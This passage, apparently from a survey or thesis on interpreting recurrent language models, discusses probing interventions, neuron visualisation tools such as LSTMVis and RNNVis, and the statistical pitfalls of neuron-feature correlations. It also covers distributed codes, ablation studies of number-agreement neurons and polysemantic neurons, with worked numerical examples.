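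The model chose the correct verb in 85.4% of ordinary sentences, up from 78.1%, and in 75.6% of nonsense sentences with the same grammar, up from 70.7%. The test has only 41 ordinary sentences, so the first improvement amounts to three sentences. The second amounts to about 18 sentences out of 369 and is more reliable.

Giulianelli and colleagues take this as evidence that their probes found features the LSTM uses. The change at the subject also persisted and affected the gates at later words, which they had not altered directly. This is a good reply to the objection that a probe may only find accidental patterns, since moving the states along such a pattern would be unlikely to correct the verb several words later. They don't report a comparison with equally large changes in random directions, which would have made the case stronger.

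Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, approached the question from the opposite side, by removing a property instead of correcting it. As Belinkov describes the method, they train a linear probe for the property and remove from each vector the part that the probe reads. For a probe with weight vector $w$, this gives

$$h' = h - \frac{w^{\top} h}{w^{\top} w} \, w$$

If $w$ is $(1, 0)$, the vector $(0.8, 0.3)$ becomes $(0, 0.3)$. Another probe may still detect the property in what is left, so researchers repeat the procedure with new probes. They then measure how much worse the model performs its original task. This ablation targets a property instead of a particular neuron.

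Elazar and colleagues applied this method to word prediction in BERT and found that a property's probing accuracy was not correlated with its importance for the task. Some information that probes easily extracted could be removed without making BERT's predictions much worse. High probing accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee that a model uses a property. This is compatible with the LSTM result, since Giulianelli and colleagues found one property that their model uses, for a task that can't be solved without it.

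The same kind of intervention could test an LSTM that answers questions. For the passage "Sandra went to the garden. Daniel went to the kitchen.", one could train a probe to predict Sandra's location from the passage states, use the probe to shift those states towards "kitchen", and then ask the model where Sandra is. If the answer changes to "kitchen" while the answer about Daniel stays the same, the model uses the information that the probe uses. If the probe now predicts "kitchen" but the model still answers "garden", the model's answer doesn't depend on that information.

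## Displays of individual neurons

A researcher can pick a neuron, colour every word or character of a text by the neuron's value, and look for a pattern, without first choosing a property as one would to train a probe. Belinkov and Glass mention an early example from 1991, when Jeffrey Elman plotted the hidden units of a recurrent network trained on an artificial language and found that they corresponded to grammatical relations such as agreement. These displays show the values that the network computes as it reads. They can look like saliency heatmaps, which show how sensitive the output is to each input.

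### Cells that follow quotations and line breaks

The best-known examples come from networks that read text one character at a time. Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained LSTMs to predict the next character in *War and Peace* (about 3.3 million characters) and the Linux kernel source code (about 6.2 million). Both contain long-range patterns that are easy to check by eye, such as an opening quotation mark or bracket that must later be closed.

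"Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks" coloured each character by $\tanh(c_t)$ for one coordinate of the cell state, from red at −1 to blue at +1. One cell started each line with a high value, which fell slowly with every character until the next line break. Another was active only inside quotations. In code, other cells were active inside comments and strings or inside the brackets after "if", and one became more active as the indentation increased.

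The LSTM equations show how a quotation cell could work. At the opening quotation mark, the input gate opens and the network writes a high value. The forget gate then stays near 1 until the closing mark, where it drops to 0. In many texts the two marks are the same character, so the current character alone can't distinguish them. The gates also receive the previous hidden state, which can differ inside and outside a quotation.

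One quotation in Karpathy and colleagues' examples is about 230 characters long. If the network adds nothing to the cell over that distance, a forget gate of 0.999 keeps 79% of the original value, and one of 0.99 keeps only 10%. During training, error signals travelled back no more than 100 characters, so the network never received direct feedback about a dependency this long. They suspect that the cell developed on shorter quotations and then generalised to longer ones.

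They also recorded how often each gate was above 0.9 or below 0.1. Several cells had forget gates above 0.9 almost all the time, so these cells can hold information for long stretches. No cell's output gate was consistently open or closed. A closed output gate keeps a cell's value out of the hidden state, which is a good reason to display cell states instead.

The network's predictions fit what the cells seem to do. Karpathy and colleagues compared the LSTM with a model that uses only the previous 20 characters. Lines in their copy of *War and Peace* break about every 70 characters, and the LSTM was distinctly better at predicting the breaks. In the Linux code, it was only slightly better at predicting a closing brace when the opening brace was at most 20 characters back, but clearly better when the distance was longer. The LSTM must therefore store this kind of information somewhere, but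 the comparison doesn't show that the displayed cells store it. Ablating a cell would test whether the output depends on it.

#### How many cells are readable

Karpathy and colleagues report that "multiple" interpretable cells exist but do not count them. Loginova and Neumann describe the share of interpretable cells as a small percentage, and Karpathy's informal estimate was about 5%. In a network the size of the best *War and Peace* model, which has three layers of 512 cells, 5% would be about 77 cells, leaving more than 1,400 unexplained.

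Other researchers have also found most neurons hard to interpret. *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019) reports that some units appear to encode meaningful features but most have no clear interpretation. *LSTM model predicting outcome of strategic thinking task exhibits representations of level-k* (2023) describes a network whose 50 activations showed no obvious order on visual inspection. A separate classifier could still extract the level of strategic thinking from them, so the activations jointly encoded information that the displays did not reveal.

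Anyone who looks through 1,536 coloured texts and keeps the clearest will also find some cells that look readable only by luck, especially if the texts are short. Luck is unlikely to explain a cell that stays active through a 230-character quotation and switches off at the end, but it could explain vaguer patterns. One could test this by fixing a rule, such as "a value above 0.5 means inside a quotation", and counting its errors on new text. Karpathy and colleagues don't report such a count.

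### Searching a corpus for similar activity

Coloured text shows one neuron's activity on one passage, and a pattern seen there may not occur elsewhere. *LSTMVis* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2016) is a tool that takes a passage and searches a large collection of text for other places where the same neurons are active.

The tool plots each neuron as a line that rises and falls above the words. The user selects a stretch of words and sets a threshold $\ell$. For a selection from word $a$ to word $b$, the tool then picks out every neuron that stays at or above the threshold throughout:

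$$S_1 = \{\, k : h_{t,k} \geq \ell \ \text{ for all } a \leq t \leq b \,\}$$

Here $h_{t,k}$ is the value of neuron $k$ at word $t$. It can come from the hidden state or the cell state, and Strobelt and colleagues found cell states easier to work with. The user can also require the neurons to be below the threshold at the word just before or just after the selection.

Suppose that three neurons have these invented values in the first sentence of the running example:

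| Neuron | Sandra | went | to | the | garden | full stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

If the user selects "Sandra went to the" with a threshold of 0.3, the tool keeps neurons 1 and 2 but not neuron 3, which falls below the threshold at "went". Also requiring the neurons to be off at "garden" removes neuron 2.

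In the second step, the tool repeats the calculation for other stretches of text. Each candidate has its own set $S_2$ of neurons that stay above the threshold, and the tool ranks candidates by how many neurons $S_1$ and $S_2$ share. Ties go to the candidate with fewer additional active neurons. The user sees the 50 best matches and can colour them by annotations such as part of speech.

The matches help the user interpret the selection. If the search for neuron 1 finds "Daniel went to the" and "Mary moved to the", the neuron may be active whenever the text has named a person but not yet the place. If every match begins with "Sandra", the neuron may respond to her name and hold its value for a few words.

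The threshold counts a neuron that stays at −0.9 throughout the selection as off. But the sign of an LSTM neuron is arbitrary, because reversing both it and the sign of the weights applied to it would leave the network's outputs unchanged. The search can therefore miss neurons that mark a phrase as clearly as the ones it finds.

#### What the searches found

Strobelt and colleagues first tried the tool on an artificial language of nested brackets, in which each digit gives the current depth. When they selected a bracket that opened the fourth level, along with the digit after it, several neurons stayed active, and the tool's matches were other stretches at level four.

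For real language, they trained an LSTM with two layers of 650 neurons to predict the next word in *Wall Street Journal* articles. Selecting the noun phrase "a very marked improvement" returned only noun phrases, none of which began with "a". Selecting "has invited" returned mainly the beginnings of verb phrases.

They write that the tool can't confirm or deny such a hypothesis. To test this one, they calculated the set of active neurons for every noun phrase and verb phrase in an annotated part of the collection. When they projected these sets onto a plane, the two kinds of phrase fell into separate regions. This is better evidence than 50 matches for one selected phrase, because it covers all the annotated phrases, including any that the search would have ranked badly.

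However, that evidence is about groups of neurons. Strobelt and colleagues rarely found a single neuron with a readable meaning in text, apart from a few for quotation marks, brackets and commas. They had more success with an LSTM trained on about 219,000 chords from rock and pop songs. One neuron switched on at the start of a common chord progression and stayed on until the progression resolved, even when its length varied. They think single neurons are easier to read where the data has regular long-term structure. This also fits Karpathy and colleagues' results, since program code and line breaks, unlike most forum answers, follow strict rules.

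#### Averaging over occurrences of a word

Ming, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks*, criticise earlier displays for concentrating on a few readable neurons, and they doubt that line plots can cope with hundreds or thousands. Strobelt and colleagues admit that their plots become hard to analyse as a whole above about 500. RNNVis, the tool that Ming and colleagues built, instead gives every neuron a score for every word. The score is the neuron's expected change when the network reads that word:

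$$s_k(w) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, h_{t,k} - h_{t-1,k} \mid x_t = w \,\right]$$

If a neuron changes by 0.5, 0.3 and −0.2 at three occurrences of "garden", its score for "garden" is the average, 0.2. This average is more stable than any single display because it covers many contexts.

Averaging a cell's change at each character also hides any behavior that depends on context. A quotation cell's activation rises at the opening mark and falls at the closing one, so if both marks are the same character, the average change at that character will be near zero. The quotation cell, the clearest in Karpathy and colleagues' collection, could therefore appear unresponsive to quotation marks.

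Ming and colleagues found that almost every word changed almost every neuron, and that a single neuron could respond strongly to a set of words. They therefore grouped neurons and words into clusters. RNNVis draws each cluster of neurons as a "memory chip" and each cluster of words as a word cloud, and places strongly related clusters near each other.

### Neurons that respond to pairs of phrases

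The networks described so far read only one text, but selecting an answer requires comparing two. *Modelling Interaction of Sentence Pair with Coupled-LSTMs* (Liu, Qiu and Huang, 2016) describes a network that reads two sentences together. Its state at position $(i, j)$ represents the first $i$ words of one sentence and the first $j$ words of the other. The cell state at that position depends on the cell states at $(i-1, j)$ and $(i, j-1)$, each with its own forget gate. The values of one neuron form a grid with a row for each word of the first sentence and a column for each word of the second.

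Liu, Qiu and Huang trained the network on pairs of sentences to decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They looked for the positions where individual neurons had their highest values. In one pair, a neuron had high values around "red" in the first sentence, "A person in a red shirt and black pants hunched over," and around "green" in the second. The correct answer for the pair was "contradiction". The neuron wasn't highly active for "black", which Liu, Qiu and Huang take as a sign that it responds to context as well as to colour words.

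They list phrase pairs that activated four other neurons:

| Neuron | Phrase pairs with high activity | Apparent theme |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | "in a pool" and "swimming"; "street" and "outside" | Location |
| 9 | "doing a skateboard" and "skateboarding"; "standing" and "seated" | Activity or posture |
| 17 | "blue jacket" and "blue jacket"; "green uniform" and "red uniform" | Colour of clothing |
| 25 | "a man" and "two girls"; "an old woman" and "two people" | Who is present |

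Looking at the highest values makes sense for this network because its pooling layer keeps only the largest value in each neuron's grid. The display therefore shows the part of the neuron's activity that later layers receive.

The themes are less tidy than the table suggests. Neuron 9 also had a high value for "sidewalk with" and "inside", which would fit better under location. Neuron 17 was active both for identical jackets and for uniforms of different colours. Identical clothing is consistent with the first sentence implying the second, while different colours suggest a contradiction. Unless the neuron's exact value differs between these cases, the network needs other neurons to tell them apart. Liu, Qiu and Huang don't say how many of the layer's 50 neurons they could interpret.

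They also trained coupled LSTMs to pick the right answer to a question from Yahoo! Answers. The better of their two designs chose correctly from five candidates 78.5% of the time, compared with 73.5% for an LSTM with attention. But they examined neurons only in the network for sentence pairs, so these examples don't show that similar neurons exist in a network that answers questions.

### A display for a question-answering model

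Loginova and Neumann applied the idea to question answering. They expected neurons to behave differently in good and bad answers, and built a web interface for comparing the two.

The model follows Tan and colleagues' QA-LSTM with attention, described earlier, with a few changes. Two stacked LSTM layers, with 96 and 64 units, process both questions and answers. The 300-dimensional word vectors come from Google News and stay fixed during training. Loginova and Neumann also replaced the margin loss with cross-entropy, which penalises low probabilities for correct labels. Their main dataset was SemEval 2017 Task 3, Subtask A, from a later edition of the competition on forum comments.

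In the first part of the interface, the user types a question. The system finds candidate answers, sorts them by cosine similarity to the question, and puts a star beside any known to be correct. It shades each word in red according to its attention weight. It rescales the shading to make small differences visible, so equally dark words in two answers may have different weights. The user can point at a word to see its exact weight, or hide all weights below a chosen value.

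The second part presents questions from the dataset, with correct answers on the left and wrong ones on the right. A tick or a cross shows whether the model accepted each answer. Three views show what happened inside the model.

The General view has heatmaps of all the neurons and a t-SNE plot, which arranges high-dimensional vectors on a plane so that similar vectors tend to be close together. The plot shows the question as a blue dot, correct answers as green dots and wrong answers as red dots. If the model has learned its task, the green dots should be closer to the blue dot than the red dots are. But t-SNE can distort distances, and its result depends heavily on perplexity (5 by default here), a setting that roughly determines how many neighbours count for each point. The model's cosine similarities are a safer guide to how close an answer is to the question, and the plot is more useful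 for seeing which answers resemble one another.

In the heatmaps, red means positive values and blue means negative ones, the reverse of Karpathy and colleagues' colours. The running example would need 768 coloured cells for the 64 neurons of the upper layer. To keep longer texts legible, the tool splits the heatmaps into panels of ten words by 32 neurons, so a 50-word comment fills ten panels. Strobelt and colleagues had abandoned heatmaps partly because they place neurons in an arbitrary order. A block of neighbouring red rows can look like a pattern but would disappear if the neurons were numbered differently.

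The Neuron view avoids this problem by showing one neuron on several texts. The user can ask for more random texts to check whether a pattern holds. This is the most valuable check in the display, because a neuron that seems to mark prices in one comment may respond to any number.

The Correlation view compares every neuron with a property of the words, so that the user doesn't have to look through all the heatmaps. Users can enter their own feature as a list of values or choose one of eight:

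- whether the word is a stopword, meaning a very common word such as "the"
- whether it consists of letters
- its length in characters
- whether it is a noun
- whether it is a verb
- whether it is an adjective
- whether it is a named entity, such as a person or a place
- whether it is a question word, such as "what" or "how"

For each neuron, the tool calculates a Pearson correlation, a Spearman correlation and a mutual information score. It prints scores above a threshold in green and scores below the negative of that threshold in red. By default, the threshold is 0.5 and the tool uses the first ten question-answer pairs of the dataset.

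#### What the heatmaps showed

While exploring the heatmaps, Loginova and Neumann observed that the model seemed to highlight words in the answers that were relevant to the question, such as "money" when someone had asked for a bank recommendation. They also observed that it often reacted to phrases such as "how much" in the question. They don't say which neurons were involved or how often this happened.

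The model's design makes the first observation harder to interpret. In the QA-LSTM, the question affects the representation of an answer only through the attention weights on the LSTM's outputs. If the heatmaps show those outputs before weighting, a neuron that is active at "money" would have the same value there even if the question were about restaurants. Its activity could then reflect the general topic of money, but not relevance to this question. One could check this by pairing the same answer with a different question, which should change the heatmaps only if they include the attention weights.

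Loginova and Neumann suggest several uses for the tool, including finding causes of errors, choosing the more explainable of two equally good models, and teaching. They also hypothesise that a system with features meaningful to humans might be harder to fool, but they test none of this. The paper reports no accuracy for the model, no user study and no ablation, so it shows what the tool can display but not whether the display is correct or helpful. They present the tool as a first step towards finding and explaining patterns automatically, and list better statistics among the improvements it needs.

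### What a correlation of 0.5 means

The Correlation view is closely related to probing. Suppose one trains a linear probe to predict a feature $z$ from a single neuron $h$, as $\hat{z}_t = w h_t + b$, by making the squared errors as small as possible. The share of the feature's variance that the probe explains is then the square of the Pearson correlation $r$:

$$1 - \frac{\sum_t (z_t - \hat{z}_t)^2}{\sum_t (z_t - \bar{z})^2} = r^2$$

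A neuron whose correlation with a feature is 0.5 explains a quarter of the feature's variance. If half of all words had the feature and the neuron was on for half of all words and off for the rest, a correlation of 0.5 would mean predicting the feature correctly for 75% of words, compared with 50% by guessing. Hupkes and colleagues' probe for the recursive strategy, which their arithmetic network apparently didn't follow, reached a correlation of 0.52, which the tool would show in green by default.

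These one-neuron probes also lack the safeguards of ordinary probing. The tool fits and scores them on the same words, and doesn't compare them with a baseline such as an untrained network.

The Spearman correlation uses ranks instead of values, so it can detect a neuron that rises steadily with word length but not in a straight line. Mutual information measures how much the neuron's value reduces uncertainty about the feature, and can also detect a neuron that goes to either extreme for nouns and stays near zero for other words. But a threshold of 0.5 makes little sense for mutual information. The score is never negative, so it can't turn red, and it can't exceed the uncertainty in the feature. For a yes-or-no feature that applies to 10% of words, that limit is 0.47 bits. Unless the tool rescales the score, even a neuron that identified those words perfectly would stay below the threshold.

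Pearson correlations for rare features have a similar problem. If a share $p$ of the words has the feature, then

$$r = \frac{\bar{h}_{\text{feature}} - \bar{h}}{\sigma_h} \sqrt{\frac{p}{1 - p}}$$

where $\bar{h}_{\text{feature}}$ is the neuron's average on words with the feature, and $\bar{h}$ and $\sigma_h$ are its average and standard deviation on all words. Suppose question words make up 2% of the text, and a neuron is on average three standard deviations above its mean when the network reads one. This would be a striking pattern in a heatmap, yet $r$ is only 0.43 and the tool wouldn't flag it.

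#### Correlations that arise by chance

With 64 neurons and eight features, there are 512 pairs to check, and some will pass the threshold by luck. For a neuron and a feature that are unrelated, the standard test converts $r$ into

$$t = r \sqrt{\frac{n - 2}{1 - r^2}}$$

where $n$ is the number of words. For a single text of 20 words and $r = 0.5$, this gives 2.45. An unrelated pair would go beyond 0.5 or −0.5 about 2.5% of the time, if the values at different words were independent and roughly followed a bell curve. Longer texts make this much rarer:

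| Number of words | Chance that an unrelated pair passes | Expected number out of 512 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.5% | 13 |
| 30 | 0.5% | 2.5 |
| 50 | 0.02% | 0.1 |

A dozen coloured scores on one short comment may therefore all be due to chance. A user can test this by repeating the calculation on a second comment. If 13 pairs passed by chance on the first comment, we would expect about 0.3 pairs to pass again on the second.

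By default, the tool uses ten question-answer pairs. Even if each had only 20 words, that would make 200 words altogether, and hardly any unrelated pair would reach 0.5 by luck. The table assumes independent words, however, and an LSTM carries its state from one word to the next. If the neuron's neighbouring values have a correlation of $\rho_h$ and the feature's have a correlation of $\rho_z$, then $n$ words are worth roughly

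$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx n \, \frac{1 - \rho_h \rho_z}{1 + \rho_h \rho_z}$$

independent ones. With both correlations at 0.9, 200 words are worth only about 21, which brings back the figures for a single short text.

This matters most for features that stay the same over long stretches, such as being inside a quotation, and users may well enter such features themselves. It matters less for most of the eight built-in features. For example, whether a word is a noun is only weakly related to whether the next one is, so $\rho_z$ is close to 0 and $n_{\text{eff}}$ is close to $n$.

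#### Features that go together

The larger problem with the built-in features is that they are correlated with one another. In the running example, the names and the noun "garden" have six letters each, and all the other tokens are shorter. If names count as nouns, the correlation between being a noun and word length is 0.875 over the twelve tokens. A neuron that responded only to length, with a correlation of 0.8, could then have a correlation of 0.7 with being a noun. The tool would print both correlations in green, and a user who had selected only the noun feature would conclude that the neuron responded to nouns.

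The partial correlation exposes this. It measures what remains of the relation between neuron $h$ and noun feature $z$ once length $g$ is taken into account:

$$r_{hz \cdot g} = \frac{r_{hz} - r_{hg}\, r_{zg}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{hg}^2)(1 - r_{zg}^2)}}$$

In this case the numerator is $0.7 - 0.8 \times 0.875 = 0$, so length accounts for the whole correlation with nouns.

A neuron that responds to only one frequent word can also appear to represent a whole category. Suppose a neuron has the value 1 at "the" and 0 everywhere else in the running example, where the stopwords are "to" and "the". Its correlation with being a stopword is 0.63, although it doesn't respond to "to". Adding more forum comments won't necessarily help, because "the" is common in all of them.

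More text would make both correlations more certain, but it would not show whether their interpretation is correct. Testing that requires words for which the features differ. For a supposed noun neuron, these would be short nouns such as "car" and long words that are not nouns, such as "unfortunately". For the stopword neuron, it would be enough to leave out "the" and recalculate the correlation.

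## Whether a single neuron has a meaning of its own

Testing a neuron on better-chosen words can show which feature it follows, but it still assumes that single neurons are the right units to study. Thirty neurons might together record that a word is a noun, even though none of them does so alone. With this kind of distributed code, no single neuron would look like a noun neuron in a heatmap.

### What the equations allow

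The LSTM's equations partly support treating neurons individually. The forget gate multiplies the cell state coordinate by coordinate, so how much each neuron retains is controlled separately. If the cell state were rotated so that each new coordinate mixed the old ones, the gates would multiply those mixtures, and the network would generally compute something different. Coordinates with this special status form a privileged basis. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) uses the term for transformers, where it means that the architecture encourages features to line up with single coordinates.

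Single neurons have no special status in the layers that read the hidden state. An attention or output layer multiplies $h_t$ by a matrix, which can combine any neurons in any proportions. If the hidden state were rotated and every matrix that reads it were adjusted to match, the model's answers would stay the same. These layers can use a feature spread over many neurons as easily as a feature held by one.

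Two neurons are enough for an example. Let $z$ be 1 if Sandra is in the garden and 0 if she isn't, and let $n$ be an unrelated quantity that is either −2 or 2. The two are independent, and both values of each are equally likely. The neurons are

$$h_1 = 0.25(z + n), \qquad h_2 = 0.25(z - n)$$

| $z$ | $n$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $2(h_1 + h_2)$ | $h_1 - h_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | −0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | −1 |
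| 0 | 2 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | −2 | −0.25 | 0.75 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 1 | 1 |

Each neuron has a correlation of only 0.24 with $z$, well below the default threshold of 0.5 in Loginova and Neumann's tool. The correlations with $n$ are 0.97 and −0.97, so a heatmap of either neuron would look like a display of $n$. Yet $z = 2(h_1 + h_2)$ exactly, and a linear probe that reads both neurons would make no mistakes. (All four values of $h_1$ differ, so a lookup table could also recover $z$ from this neuron alone, but a linear layer can't.)

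Whether the model uses $z$ depends on the next layer. If the output layer uses only $h_1 - h_2$, which equals $0.5n$, then $z$ can be decoded perfectly but has no effect on the answer.

Such mixtures make an LSTM's cell state harder to update. Suppose these two values were cell-state coordinates and Sandra left the garden, so that the network had to set $z$ to 0 and keep $n$. A forget gate can only shrink a whole coordinate, including the part that comes from $n$, so the network would have to compute $0.25z$ from its previous hidden state and subtract it from both coordinates. If $z$ had its own coordinate, closing one forget gate would be enough. One would therefore expect a feature to have its own neuron mainly when the network has to keep or drop it independently of others, although training may not find the most convenient arrangement.

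### Removing one neuron at a time

Ablation can test whether a neuron matters by setting it to a fixed value, often zero, and running the network again. But a large effect doesn't prove that the neuron alone carries the feature. Suppose the output layer answers "yes" when $2(h_1 + h_2)$ is above 0.5. With $h_1$ set to zero, the layer gets two of the four cases wrong, which is no better than guessing, even though $h_1$ held only half of the code.

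Ablation can also create an effect that wasn't there. If the output layer computes $h_1 - h_2$, setting $h_1$ to zero leaves $-h_2 = 0.25n - 0.25z$, so the output now depends on $z$, which it ignored before. An ablation is therefore more convincing if the researcher can also explain what the neuron does in the intact network.

*The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2019) comes closest to such an explanation. It covers subject–verb agreement, the task on which Giulianelli and colleagues used probes to correct an LSTM's verbs. In "the boys near the car greet the guy", the model has to give "greet" a higher probability than "greets", although "car", the noun just before the verb, is singular. The LSTM had two layers of 650 neurons each and had learned to predict the next word of Wikipedia text. Lakretz and colleagues set the 1,300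 neurons to zero one at a time and counted how often the model still gave the correct verb form the higher probability.

Two neurons, numbers 776 and 988, stood out. The table gives accuracy in percent, with a dash where ablation lowered it by less than 10%:

| Words between subject and verb | Subject | Noun in between | Intact model | Without 776 | Without 988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Either | None | 100 | – | – |
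| "openly and deliberately" | Plural | None | 99.3 | 79.2 | – |
| "openly and deliberately" | Singular | None | 98.7 | – | 82.0 |
| "near the car" | Plural | Singular | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| "near the cars" | Singular | Plural | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| "near the car kindly" | Plural | Singular | 99.2 | 63.7 | – |
| "near the cars kindly" | Singular | Plural | 91.2 | – | 54.0 |

No other neuron's removal consistently brought accuracy close to chance on the hard sentences. Neuron 776 mattered only for plural subjects and 988 only for singular ones. This doesn't look like the two-neuron mixture, where removing either neuron causes errors for both values of $z$.

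The results also depended on the test sentences. On a set of naturally occurring sentences, removing neuron 776 lowered accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, but removing neuron 988, the singular neuron, had no comparable effect. A researcher who tested only those sentences could have missed neuron 988.

The gates let the two neurons retain the subject's number. At a subject with the number a neuron tracks, the forget gate clears the old value and the input gate lets in a new one. The forget gate then stays near 1 and the input gate closes, so "car" doesn't overwrite the number of "boys". The input gate remains slightly open at the word just after the subject. Lakretz and colleagues speculate that this helps with compound nouns, where the second noun carries the number. Both neurons' output weights also clearly separate singular verb forms from plural ones.

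A third neuron, number 1150, seems to control the timing. Its cell state rises between the subject and its verb and drops right afterwards, even when another verb comes in between. It has exceptionally strong connections to 776 and 988, positive to their forget gates and negative to their input gates, so while it is active it pushes both neurons to keep their stored values. Lakretz and colleagues replicated their key findings in networks with other random starting weights and settings, so the arrangement isn't specific to one training run.

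The same network also has a distributed code for number. Removing 776 or 988 did little harm in easy sentences, where the verb followed the subject directly or after one or two adverbs. Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear probe on the cell states of all the other neurons, recorded at the subject. The probe still identified the subject's number correctly for several words, but by the second noun it was systematically wrong, because these neurons now encoded that noun's number instead. Ten neurons in the second layer behaved this way. Removing all ten lowered accuracy on the easy sentences significantly more than removing ten random neurons.

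Whether this LSTM uses dedicated neurons for number therefore depends on how far the verb is from the subject. The two specialised neurons behave as we would expect from the argument about forget gates, since the network has to keep the subject's number while other information changes.

Specialised neurons also occur in LSTMs that predict labels. *What Part of the Neural Network Does This?* (2019) reports that removing an arbitrary neuron had little effect on overall accuracy, but removing neurons specialised in a label significantly reduced accuracy on that label.

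### A readable neuron that isn't needed

In 2017, Alec Radford, Rafal Jozefowicz and Ilya Sutskever reported what became known as the sentiment neuron. Their network had only learned to generate text, but one of its neurons correlated with the sentiment of a sentence, according to *BARTSmiles* (2022). Donnelly and Roegiest write in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations* (2019) that Radford and colleagues claimed this neuron held enough information to predict sentiment in reviews accurately.

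Donnelly and Roegiest found that removing the sentiment neuron hardly changed a classifier's ability to detect sentiment, and might even improve it. The classifier also did better with 100 randomly chosen neurons than with that neuron.

This shows that sentiment is available elsewhere in the network, but a neuron can be redundant and still represent sentiment. One neuron against a hundred is also an uneven contest. If each of $m$ neurons has a correlation of $\rho$ with sentiment and their noise is independent, the correlation of their average with sentiment is

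$$\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{\rho^2 + (1 - \rho^2)/m}}$$

For $\rho = 0.2$ and $m = 100$, this is 0.90. None of these hundred neurons would stand out in a heatmap, but together they predict sentiment well. Neurons in a real network share some of their noise, so combining them will usually help less.

The experiment tests what a sentiment classifier needs, which may differ from what the LSTM needs to generate text. Lakretz and colleagues' ablations address the latter by measuring the effect on the language model's own predictions.

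Donnelly and Roegiest took the neuron's value from the cell state after the last word. They also found that this final state is particularly sensitive to the end of the text, according to the abstract published by Kira Systems, their employer. The neuron's final value may therefore reflect a review's closing sentence more than the whole review.

### How many neurons a feature needs

To count neurons for many features at once, Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, trained linear probes on LSTMs for translation and language modelling. They added a penalty on the probe's weights $\theta$ to its training loss:

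$$\lambda_1 \sum_k |\theta_k| + \lambda_2 \sum_k \theta_k^2$$

The first term pushes the probe to rely on few neurons. The second spreads weight across neurons that behave alike, instead of concentrating it on an arbitrary one of them. Dalvi and colleagues then ranked the neurons by the size of their weights and counted how many of the top neurons made up a quarter of the total weight.

In the translation models, a couple of neurons were enough for the names of months. Sentence endings and question adverbs such as "when" each needed fewer than ten, while nouns, verbs and adjectives needed several dozen. Small, fixed groups of words tend to need fewer neurons than open-ended groups. These counts are useful for comparing features, but they would change with a cut-off other than a quarter.

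They also retrained the probe on only the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked neurons. For English parts of speech, the accuracy in percent was:

| Neurons the probe can read | Translation model | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| All | 93.5 | 92.9 |
| Top 20% | 91.2 | 89.4 |
| Top 10% | 89.1 | 85.8 |
| Bottom 20% | 87.2 | 79.2 |
| Bottom 10% | 80.6 | 62.4 |

The probe does well even with the lowest-ranked neurons, especially in the translation model, so this information is widely spread. But a rule that gives each word its most frequent tag already scores 91.6%. Much of the information the probe uses may therefore be the identity of the word, which many neurons can carry.

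The same division appears in transformers. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) found verbs distributed over many neurons and interjections concentrated in fewer. *BARTSmiles*, which studies a model of molecules, reports an intermediate case. One neuron scored 0.77 on a chemical property, where guessing would score 0.5, and seven together scored 0.987, so the single neuron carried a real but incomplete signal.

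Activations that show no readable pattern when displayed are weaker evidence of a distributed code. *LSTM model predicting outcome of strategic thinking task exhibits representations of level-k* describes an LSTM that predicts a bot's moves in a game like rock-paper-scissors. The bot's level is the number of steps of "what does the other player expect me to do?" it reasons through. The LSTM's 50 activations showed no obvious order, but after a few rounds the classifier identified the level in over 99% of test cases. When the experimenter spliced together two games that the bot played at different levels, the classifier soon switched to the new level.

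The paper concludes from visual inspection that the level isn't encoded in individual activations. A distributed code like the two-neuron example would look patternless, but a single neuron with a complicated relation to the level might too. The classifier has a hidden layer, so it could detect a relation that visual inspection misses. Training the same classifier on each of the 50 neurons separately would be a better test.

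### Neurons that respond to more than one thing

Even when a neuron responds much more strongly to some words than to others, its meaning may be unclear. Dalvi and colleagues list the ten words that most activated a neuron for months. Nine are months, and the other is "presidential". Another neuron's activation was strongly positive for "supports" and strongly negative for "misappropriated", so it apparently marks two kinds of verb with opposite signs.

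Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to seemingly unrelated inputs. Searching a collection of text, as LSTMVis does, may reveal only one of a neuron's triggers. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, therefore constructed inputs instead. They used gradients to adjust a five-word phrase so that it increased a neuron's activation, with a method that gradually settles on real words. Their network used GRUs and was trained on picture captions.

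For a neuron labelled "race", the caption phrase with the highest activation was "finish line at a horse", at 9.45. The constructed phrase reached 13.32 and mixed words for horses with "motocycles" (the spelling in the network's vocabulary). Poerner and colleagues took this to mean that one neuron can respond to different concepts. The survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2021) instead describes the neuron as a general "racing" neuron.

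The survey's interpretation is more convincing because this neuron is in the output layer, and its value is the network's score for "race" as the next word. That score should be high before a mention of any kind of race. The case shows that a text search can make a neuron look more specific than it is, but not that hidden neurons mix unrelated concepts. Poerner and colleagues tested hidden neurons in groups because a single one was too easy to push to its maximum. They also cite a report that GRUs, unlike LSTMs, convey information through highly distributed patterns.

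### Choosing which neurons to test

Testing every combination of neurons is impossible even in a small network, so researchers rank neurons and test those at the top. In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) compared three rankings for properties such as tense and gender, using a multilingual BERT with 768 neurons per layer. The first, from Dalvi and colleagues, used the weights of a linear probe. The second used a Gaussian probe, which assumes that each neuron's values follow a bell curve. The third, Antverg and Belinkov's own, used no probe and compared each neuron's average values across labels.

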